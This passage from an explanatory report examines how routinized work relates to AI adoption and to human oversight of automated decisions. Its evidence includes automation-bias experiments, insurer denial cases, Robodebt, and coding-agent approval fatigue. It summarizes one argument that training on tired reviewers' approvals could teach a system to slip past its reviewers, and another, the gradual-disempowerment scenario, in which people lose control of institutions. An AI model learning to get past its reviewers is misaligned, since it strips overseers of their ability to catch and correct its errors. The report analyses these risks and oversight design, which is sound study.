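| Monotonous, repetitive tasks | −0.7 (not significant) | −0.5 (not significant) |

Repetitive work makes no clear difference to AI use. Control over one's own work seems to matter until Henseke accounts for the other characteristics, probably because people who have it also tend to do more abstract tasks and have more influence. But a say in workplace decisions still matters after accounting for tasks. This is some of the best evidence that how an employer runs a workplace affects AI use separately from the tasks people do there.

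People with more influence at work use AI more, which is the opposite of what a simple reading of the displacement claim would suggest. However, like the American survey of AI use, this survey doesn't cover systems that an employer runs without the worker. Freedom at work may make people more likely to adopt AI themselves and less likely to have an employer impose it on them, and the survey captures only the first effect.

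A single survey round also can't establish whether low autonomy or AI use came first. Henseke cites a Danish study in which Holm and Lorenz found that workers who received orders from AI had less autonomy and a more constrained pace. In high-skilled jobs, receiving information from AI instead was associated with higher skills. So low autonomy could be a result of AI as well as a reason for not using it.

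Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison using Eurofound's questions about numerical targets and quality standards, which are a much closer measure of routinization than monotony is. The answers could show whether people with targets use AI differently from people who do the same tasks without them. A study of displacement would still need to follow the jobs over time.

### What tax firms plan for clerks and advisers

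Employers decide whether to replace people, so it makes sense to survey them. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed German tax advisers, most of them self-employed, between November 2024 and April 2025 and kept 1,736 responses. The typical firm had nine employees. People in four occupations work together in this industry, from clerks who do bookkeeping and payroll to auditors.

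The research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency rates how much of each occupation a machine could do. If current technology could fully perform eight of an occupation's ten core tasks, the occupation scores 80%. Tax clerks score 100% because ordinary accounting software can handle each of their core tasks.

Brüll and colleagues asked respondents for their own estimates. They then showed three randomly chosen groups the official ratings for some or all of the four occupations, while a fourth group saw only its own answers. Most respondents had guessed too low. The table gives the results for people who saw all the ratings. The last column shows how much the change in beliefs raised their expected growth in revenue per hour.

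| Occupation | Official rating | Average rise in respondents' estimates, in points | Rise in expected growth of revenue per hour, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 13.1 | 7.3 |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| Auditor | 57% | 9.3 | 4.1 |

Employers became more convinced that software could do the clerks' work, but their hiring and firing plans for the next three years stayed about the same, as did their actual job advertisements. They expected profits to grow by an extra 2.6 percentage points and wages by only an extra 0.3. The share planning further training rose by about 5 percentage points, from 76%.

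These employers had unusual reasons to keep their clerks. In 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk. The government also fixes many of the fees, so a firm that becomes more productive can't easily undercut competitors and has more to gain from serving extra clients with the same staff. Some respondents said that clients want to talk to a person, and that some clients still bring in a year's receipts in a shoebox. A clerk who sorts those receipts and calls the client about a missing invoice does more than the official list of core tasks suggests.

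The experiment is therefore a warning against predicting job losses from the routineness of tasks, even when the rating is 100%. It is weaker evidence about routinized jobs, because a clerk in an office of nine people may have a good deal of discretion. A company that employs 500 people to enter tax data might react differently to the same information. Another reason for caution is that firms that already used AI regularly planned fewer dismissals after seeing the ratings but also less hiring, which would reduce employment quietly, as in call centers.

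### Routinized physical work and unscripted digital work

Routinization does not by itself determine where AI replaces people. If it did, warehouses and fast-food restaurants would be far ahead of software companies. Bussewitz describes scanners on a warehouse conveyor belt that checked whether workers inspected hundreds of items per hour. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that Burger King has announced a headset chatbot called Patty, which tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you and warns them when the soda fountain is running low. In both workplaces the new technology supervises people who still do the work. Robots have taken over some of the carrying in warehouses, but language models have made little difference to the lifting and packing.

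Few programmers or freelance translators work from a script, yet Henseke's index puts computing professionals among the most exposed workers in Europe and food preparation assistants among the least. Henseke also cites two studies of online freelance platforms, by Demirci and colleagues and by Teutloff and colleagues, which found falling demand for the kinds of work AI can do.

The next table compares these jobs by what they offer someone who wants to train or test an AI system.

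| Work | How closely employers prescribe it | Digital record of the work | Ready-made score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call center | Closely | Full text or sound of each conversation | Handling time, ratings, repeat calls |
| Warehouse packing | Closely | When each item moved, but seldom how | Items per hour |
| Fast-food cooking | Closely | Orders and times | Speed of service |
| Programming | Loosely | The code and every change to it | Automated tests |
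| Freelance translation | Loosely | The original next to the translation | Client ratings and editors' corrections |

The first three jobs are all routinized, but only the call center's records contain the work itself. Programming and translation have such records without much routinization. Programmers keep a history of their code so that they can undo mistakes, and they split large projects into tickets so that several people can work at once. Freelance platforms divide work into small jobs with a description, a price and a rating because strangers couldn't trade otherwise. Translation agencies have long stored translated sentences for reuse, and often pay less when a sentence repeats. None of these practices required managers to time the work, but they give AI developers examples, scores, separate cases and prices, much as a call center does.

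Metric-driven management is therefore probably one of several things that make work easy to automate. It helps automation when the metrics come with a digital record of what the worker produced, but much less when the output is physical, such as a packed box. These five jobs are illustrations and can't replace a statistical test. They also can't separate the effect of having records from the effect of being digital, because nearly all digital work leaves records.

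### Recording staff to train AI agents

Some employers now collect examples of work directly from people whose jobs they never routinized. In April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, which logs employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its AI models. Meta said its "models need real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). It also said it would not use the data for anything else.

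More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the program. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, reports that in early June the company let employees ask for an exemption or pause the logging for up to half an hour at a time. Later that month Meta decided to suspend the program while it investigated security concerns, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech*.

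Meta's method resembles record-playback, which copied a machinist's movements without written rules. If many employers adopt it, almost any computer job could supply training examples, and a history of scripts and quotas would predict less about which jobs AI takes over. Call centers would still have one advantage for developers, because they have usually graded the results of the work, and keystrokes alone don't show whether it was done well.

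Workers' power may matter as much as data. Meta's employees are well paid and hard to replace, and they won concessions within two months. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organize, told Bussewitz that employers often try out their most intrusive data collection on the workers with the least power. Many of those workers have routinized jobs. AI systems may learn from their work first because these workers are less able to refuse, even if their work is no easier to learn than a programmer's.

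## Studies of people who review automated decisions

Effective oversight requires information, competence, time and authority, and an employer can take away all four long before adopting AI. The table shows how a medical claims clerk might lose them.

| What a reviewer needs | How routinization can remove it | What this means for the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Standard forms keep only what the procedure uses | The clerk sees a diagnosis code but not the doctor's notes |
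| Competence | Each worker learns one fragment of the job | The clerk can match codes but can't judge whether a treatment made sense |
| Time | A target sets how many cases to finish | Forty claims an hour leave 90 seconds for each |
| Authority | Only a supervisor may make exceptions | The clerk has to apply the rule even when the result looks wrong |

This clerk would make a poor reviewer of AI decisions. But the clerk had little control before AI either, and people in less routinized jobs may be poor reviewers too.

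### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes two forms: people follow wrong advice, and they overlook problems that the machine fails to flag.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments on both forms in medicine. In the clearest one, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the product. The researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

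| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the danger in a real clinic. Part of each gap exists because correct suggestions raised the radiologists' accuracy. Systems in clinical use are also wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The differences between the groups are more informative. All three did about equally well with correct suggestions, but with incorrect ones the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones.

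This fits the prediction from Braverman's theory that people who know the whole job catch more of a machine's mistakes. The support is only indirect, because an inexperienced radiologist is still learning a skilled profession, which differs from working for years in a job from which the employer has removed the skill.

A smaller study tested the second form of automation bias. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

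Training may not be enough to prevent such mistakes. In another experiment, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model available. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three cases. These doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The experiment had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

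The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. In a job with a quota, every correction also puts the worker further behind, so managing by metrics could lead even competent people to accept bad output.

Automation bias may have less to do with machines than its name implies. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally. People who have spent years deferring to a supervisor might therefore also defer to software, but the experiment did not compare people with different work histories.

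Reviewers can also rely too little on a tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky judges, who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool and then gradually returned to their old habits. Judges have ample authority to override a tool, but doing so doesn't improve their decisions if the tool is right. Sánchez reviews a trial of 50 doctors in which those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%, so a reviewer who changes many of a tool's decisions may be making them worse.

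### Does using AI erode skill?

Competence can also decline after AI arrives. The most often cited evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues, who studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centers. The centers had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without the software, the doctors found adenomas, which are precancerous growths, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before it came into routine use and in 22.4% during the three months after.

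Other things may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

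| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had access to it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last.

The results of the two studies are more consistent than their headlines suggest. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%, with a 95% range from 11% to 47%. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by 7%, with a range from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. Both results are compatible with a modest loss of skill. Another possibility is that the Polish doctors, who had AI for some patients and not for others, paid less attention when it was off, whereas the Norwegian doctors had to get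 used to working without it.

Skill loss of this kind would complicate the claim that oversight weakens first in routinized work. An endoscopist has much more skill to lose than a clerk who matches codes. If using AI does erode competence, the largest declines should therefore come in skilled jobs, even if people in routinized jobs remain the weaker reviewers.

### Bainbridge's irony, and a version for AI agents

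The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something goes wrong. The operator is then responsible for the hardest part of the job but no longer gets the daily practice that would prepare them for it.

A more reliable machine makes the problem worse because its operator gets less practice at stepping in. Suppose an operator handles 50 cases a day. If the machine fails once in 100 cases, the operator has to step in every two days. If it fails once in 10,000, the operator steps in about once in 200 working days and may have forgotten how. Bainbridge also warned that the first people to watch an automated system can rely on skills they gained by doing the work by hand, but their successors won't have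 those skills.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." Someone who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions and judging whether they are safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts. Some programmers assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. The less users examine the work, the less they understand it, and the worse they become at noticing mistakes.

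Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop that Bainbridge's industrial machines did not have. Developers often train AI systems on human approval, and a tired reviewer tends to approve a confident, easy summary. If developers count that approval as a success, training will favor such summaries, which make the next reviewer less careful. The system could learn to get past its reviewers without any developer intending it.

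This loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't document a system that has gone through it. Their evidence on skill loss also comes largely from people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than from people who supervise AI. Reading an agent's code critically might preserve some skills. The Norwegian trial is also a reason to doubt that using AI for a period always leaves people less skilled.

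Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, often as part of a long plan. Another objection is that better-aligned AI won't need watching. They answer that alignment usually relies on human ratings, so careless raters would undermine the method that was supposed to make human oversight unnecessary. This reply is weaker against methods that use other AI systems as raters, though those methods reduce the human role further.

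Mitchell and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on how an employer organized the job before AI. Their main examples are programmers, who have plenty of discretion. If they are right, oversight will weaken wherever people supervise agents for long enough, and knowing which jobs were already run by scripts and quotas won't help much in predicting where it weakens first.

### Large numbers of decisions with little review

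Some of the clearest failures of oversight come from organizations that make hundreds of thousands of similar decisions. The software in these cases is fairly simple, so it is easier to see how much of the harm came from management.

#### Cigna

The nonprofit news organization ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected claims, drawing on internal records and former employees. Cigna's software checked whether the test or treatment in each claim was on the company's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the software marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed off. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

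Former employees said Cigna's doctors never opened the patients' files, and one said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. The doctors received monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had handled, and one doctor had denied 121,000 in two months. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it disputed that doctors rejected claims without examining them.

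The software, which Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier, only looked things up in a list. The reviewers were qualified doctors with the formal authority to refuse, but they lacked information and time, both of which the company controlled.

Cigna had a financial reason to review denials so little. Denying a claim after an ordinary review could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company used to pay many small claims without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to its list of automated denials and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Since a proper review might cost more than that, the denials made financial sense only if hardly anyone reviewed them. The small size of each claim limited what Cigna could spend on review, just as a low wage limits what an employer can spend on checking a machine's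 work.

Before the list existed, Cigna paid these small claims without careful review, so the case only partly fits the oversight claim. The list changed the default from paying to refusing, and the doctor's signature made the refusal look like a medical judgment. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer can deny a claim on medical grounds, which is presumably why Cigna needed the signature.

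#### naviHealth

Reviewers at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, lacked authority. naviHealth's software predicted how long an older patient would need nursing-home rehabilitation. Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, found that a medical director had cited a prediction of 16.6 days to argue that a patient no longer qualified for coverage.

The Association of Health Care Journalists (2024) summarizes what the reporters learned about the staff. Case managers had to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, and later within 1%. For a prediction of 16.6 days, 3% is half a day and 1% is four hours. When employees argued that a patient needed a longer stay, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards adds that employees who strayed from the predictions risked losing their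 jobs.

UnitedHealth and naviHealth told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. A spokesman also said in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* that naviHealth did not use it to make coverage decisions. A lawsuit over the algorithm is ongoing. It has survived a major challenge and forced UnitedHealth to hand over internal information, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

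A prediction can be useful guidance if staff may depart from it. Staff lost that freedom under the target, and would have lost it however good the algorithm was. The target could also have hidden the algorithm's mistakes. If coverage ends when the software predicts patients will leave, they tend to leave at about that time, which makes the prediction look accurate.

The target at naviHealth referred to the algorithm's own predictions, so it can't have existed before the algorithm. Because this routinization came in with the software, as it did for many machinists under numerical control, nobody could have used it beforehand to predict where oversight would fail.

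#### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used even simpler software. From 2016, the government looked for overpaid welfare benefits by dividing a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and honestly claimed benefits. The calculation gave an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing, and so produced a debt that didn't exist.

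Before the scheme, staff normally looked into such a mismatch, for example by contacting the employer. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on this kind of averaging was unlawful, and in 2023 a royal commission condemned the scheme. The computer had calculated the averages correctly, but officials had decided to treat an average as proof and to remove the human check that would have exposed the mistake.

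### When standardized work is easier to oversee

Standardization can also help reviewers find mistakes, because similar decisions are easier to count, sample and audit. An outside doctor could have reviewed a random sample of 300 of Cigna's 300,000 denials. At ten minutes per file, that would take 50 hours, half the time Cigna's doctors spent on all 300,000. If 30 of the 300 were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 7% and 13%, which would mean at least 20,000 incorrect denials. A small law firm's advice would be much harder to audit this way because its cases differ so much.

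Breast cancer screening is the best example of standardized work that people oversee well. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes it as repetitive work in which radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. In many countries, two radiologists read each examination. If they miss a cancer, the woman may develop symptoms before her next screening, so the program eventually learns about many of its mistakes.

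A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI system assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez summarizes.

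| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. The difference in the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial's results make an increase of more than 18% unlikely. Screening programs elsewhere have had similar results outside randomized trials. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection with AI rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings in Denmark, and that in a German study of about 463,000 women it was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without.

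Better results do not prove that the radiologists catch the AI system's mistakes. Imagine 1,000 women with cancer, of whom radiologists working alone would find 740. An AI system correctly flags 900 of the cancers, and with its help the radiologists find 85% of those. On the 100 it misses, they relax and find only 39%. Together they find:

900 × 0.85 + 100 × 0.39 = 765 + 39 = 804

The program now finds 64 more cancers even though its radiologists have become much worse at noticing cancers the AI misses. A trial can therefore succeed despite automation bias. The trial tested whether the radiologists and the AI work well together, which is what patients care about most, but a test of oversight would have to examine separately the cases the AI got wrong.

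The radiologists in Sweden had much of what the reviewers at Cigna and naviHealth lacked. They could see the whole image and had years of training, and a human was responsible for the final decision. Checking the AI's output also took fairly little effort. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a doctor can just look at the area it marks, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one.

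Mammogram reading is highly standardized but not deskilled. Comparing it with the work at Cigna and naviHealth suggests that standard cases make mistakes easier to find, while deskilling, withheld information and tight targets stop people from finding or correcting them. A single score for how routinized a job is could combine these opposing effects and show no relationship with oversight.

### Programmers who approve without reading

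Many programmers let AI agents act with little or no review, even though they have a lot of discretion, they understand the work, and few of them have to meet a quota of approvals. If people in routinized jobs are the first to stop checking AI, programmers should be among the last.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file. According to data Anthropic published in February 2026, reported by The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

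Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about a broad class of commands.

A 97% approval rate might be reasonable, since most commands are harmless. To find out whether people were reading the requests, the company had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Once per session, the vendor replaced a request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

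Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most programmers. But low stakes alone can't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were just as low at the start. The decline looks like what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue," in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

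Programmers review plans more carefully than permission requests. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans. Programmers know how to think about the questions a plan involves, and they see plans far less often than permission requests, which require the same yes-or-no decision dozens or even hundreds of times a day. Permission requests in effect gave programmers a small routinized job inside a job with a lot of freedom, and they did the routinized part badly.

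Experienced users may also be using their attention better. The Decoder reports that they interrupt the agent in about 9% of its steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is a sensible way to supervise work that people can undo, but a poor one when the agent can delete a customer database in a second.

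These figures refute a strong version of the oversight claim, that discretion and skill keep review from becoming a formality. They don't show that programmers check less carefully than claims clerks, because the study did not give clerks the same test. How an employer or a software company designs the review seems to matter at least as much as how routinized the reviewer's job used to be.

### What European law requires, and when

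Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time per decision.

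These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The new date for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include many used for hiring or for deciding on public benefits, is December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, it is August 2, 2028. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, is that companies were supposed to have technical standards to work from before the rules applied.

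Article 14 requires more than a human signature, which matters because state laws requiring a doctor's review did not prevent 1.2-second reviews at Cigna. But an inspector who sees only a training certificate and an override button could miss a quota that makes both useless. Better evidence would be records of how long reviewers spend on each case and what happens to those who often disagree with the system.

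### Designing the work of review

Mitchell and colleagues collect measures that developers and employers could take. Some address competence, such as having reviewers regularly do the task without AI. Others address authority and incentives, such as removing output targets and not letting people review work they benefit from.

Reviewers can also write down their own answer before they see the machine's. This should reduce automation bias, but the employer saves little because a person still does the whole job. A company could limit the cost by requiring this step only for a random tenth of cases, or only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

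They also recommend asking for approval less often and grouping related actions, so that a reviewer can judge a complete piece of work. Cigna's doctors also approved cases in batches, but a batch of 50 unrelated patients is not a single piece of work that a reviewer can understand as a whole.

The most informative measure is how many planted errors reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge performance. That could turn a remedy for badly designed review into another form of algorithmic management, and reviewers who know that their pay depends on planted errors may learn to recognize those and neglect the rest.

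Planted errors would also help test the oversight claim directly. None of the studies above measured both how routinized a job was before AI arrived and how well people in that job then oversaw the AI. Researchers could give the same AI decisions, with the same planted errors, to claims staff at an insurer that used scripts and quotas before 2022 and at one that did not. In the first round, everyone would have the full file, enough time and permission to overrule the AI. If the scripted staff still caught fewer errors, the likely reason would be lower competence. In the second round, both groups would work under their employer's normal rules, and any further drop would come from the information, time or authority that those rules take away.

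## What gradual replacement implies for human control

Planted errors can show whether a reviewer catches a particular mistake. A broader worry is that people could lose influence over whole companies and governments. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power.

### Why institutions need people

Their argument has six steps:

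1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work, the systems need people less, so people have less influence over them.
4. The systems already reward some things that hurt people, such as addictive products, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
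5. Problems in one system spread to the others. Companies that grow rich from AI, for instance, can lobby for laws that make them richer.
6. If all the systems drift the same way, people may end up unable to direct resources or affect what happens, possibly for good.

The second step is the unusual one. Kulveit and colleagues think a government's need for its citizens may constrain it more than elections do. A government needs people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff its offices, which gives it a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Similarly, companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and for more than a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labor.

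Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to countries that depend on oil revenue. A government with enough oil revenue doesn't need to tax its citizens and tends to listen to them less. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that a country's existing institutions matter a lot. However, Norway still needs its people to work, so its example doesn't show how a government would behave if it needed hardly any of them.

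This outcome can happen even if nobody wants it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar process as a series of "small, apparently sensible decisions," each of which saves time or money. A company that insists on human managers falls behind one that lets AI decide, so it starts letting AI decide too. People then lose the skills they would need to take back control, and switching the systems off becomes too expensive to consider.

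All this is reasoning about incentives, with little direct evidence so far. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, for example, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision.

### From caseworkers to system designers

Workers who can refuse, delay or make exceptions have some influence over an institution that depends on them. They lose much of that influence if their job is reduced to pressing a button, even if the institution still needs someone to press it. The history of routinization suggests that judgment might pass from workers to AI in two stages. First, an employer moves it from workers to written rules and the managers who write them, as Taylor did when he moved planning off the shop floor. Later, it moves from the managers to AI models.

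The political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) explains what is at stake in the first stage. Lipsky studied public employees, such as police officers and welfare workers, who deal with citizens directly and have substantial discretion. Their decisions and routines, he wrote, "effectively become the public policies they carry out." A law can say that parents should help pay for a student's education unless they are unwilling, but someone still has to decide whether a particular father is unwilling or just slow to answer letters. The same discretion lets officials make an exception when a rule produces an absurd result, or act slowly when an order seems wrong.

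*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) shows how officials at the Dutch student grants office lost their discretion. They used to know most of their students. They decided who was gifted and poor enough for a grant, estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals, and in practice they pressed a button to accept.

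A detailed new law in 1986 removed even this step. Clerks typed in forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at the application only if the student formally objected. Later, students began to enter their own data, so the clerks' jobs began to disappear too. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy because the system's designers matter most in it.

Much of the office's routinization came with its computers rather than before them, which makes routinization harder to use as a forecast of automation. Bovens and Zouridis attribute the standardization partly to growing numbers of applicants, but also to the computers. A computer that prints decisions needs fixed categories of decision, which in turn require a fixed method of assessment and fixed questions on the form. Each step that the office automated therefore forced it to standardize the step before.

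When Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens returned to the subject in *Automated Discretion* (2020), such systems were normal in the Netherlands. Computers decided 77% of child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people file each year. Agencies had also linked their systems. The tax office's figure for a person's income goes into a national database that other agencies use to calculate benefits, so one mistake can affect decisions at several agencies.

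These are programmed rules, much simpler than current AI, and they didn't eliminate discretion. Someone had to turn vague legal terms into exact instructions, and the designers of the student grants system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected. Officials who still enter data can also adjust it to get the result they want. Zouridis and colleagues cite a study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that frontline officials still had room for interpretation but that the computer system hid it. A researcher who looks only at the official procedure could easily miss this discretion.

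#### The case against discretion

The old grants office could be unfair and arbitrary. Its officials gave girls less money than boys on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. Two students in the same situation could get different amounts and might not find out why.

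Officials can use their discretion to help one applicant and hurt another, while a computer that lacks what officials observe in person treats both applicants the same. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that decisions followed the law much better when an expert system fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily. Leaving a person in charge of the rest may therefore be worse than either full automation or ordinary human judgment.

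But fixed rules can also be arbitrary. Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the automated system that replaced this procedure, a camera photographs the license plate, a computer sends a fixed fine, and a missing sign no longer reduces the amount.

### A benefits office in both stages

A hypothetical office receives 20,000 applications for housing benefit a year, and each of its 40 caseworkers handles 500. They depart from the usual rule in 5% of cases, or 1,000 a year. Perhaps 800 of these exceptions are for good reasons, such as an applicant missing a deadline while in the hospital, and 200 come from favoritism or prejudice.

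The ministry then writes detailed rules and buys software to apply them. Ten clerks enter forms, and five managers maintain the rules and grant about 200 hardship exceptions a year. Some years later, the ministry lets an AI model judge the hardship cases and draft changes to the rules, and two officials sign off on what it produces.

| | Caseworkers decide | Rules decide | A model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
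| Ordinary applications | 40 caseworkers | Software, with 10 clerks entering forms | The model |
| Hardship cases | The same caseworkers | 5 managers | The model, with 2 officials signing |
| Changes to the rules | The ministry, and the caseworkers' own habits | The managers | The model, with the same 2 officials signing |
| People with the power to refuse a bad order | 40 | 5 | 2 |

Suppose the ministry orders the office to cut off a group of people who are legally entitled to help, and each person with power to refuse has a 5% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is:

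1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 87% with 40 people, 23% with five, and 10% with two. Most of the fall happens before AI arrives.

The calculation overstates the old office's advantage. Its caseworkers share a boss and a lunchroom, so they probably wouldn't decide independently, and one who refuses protects only their own 500 applicants, while a manager who refuses to change the rules protects all 20,000. The ten clerks also provide some protection, because they can still complain to a supervisor or call a newspaper. Even so, having fewer people with the power to refuse makes it less likely that anyone will, and those few have far more influence than the people they replaced.

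### Two opposed predictions

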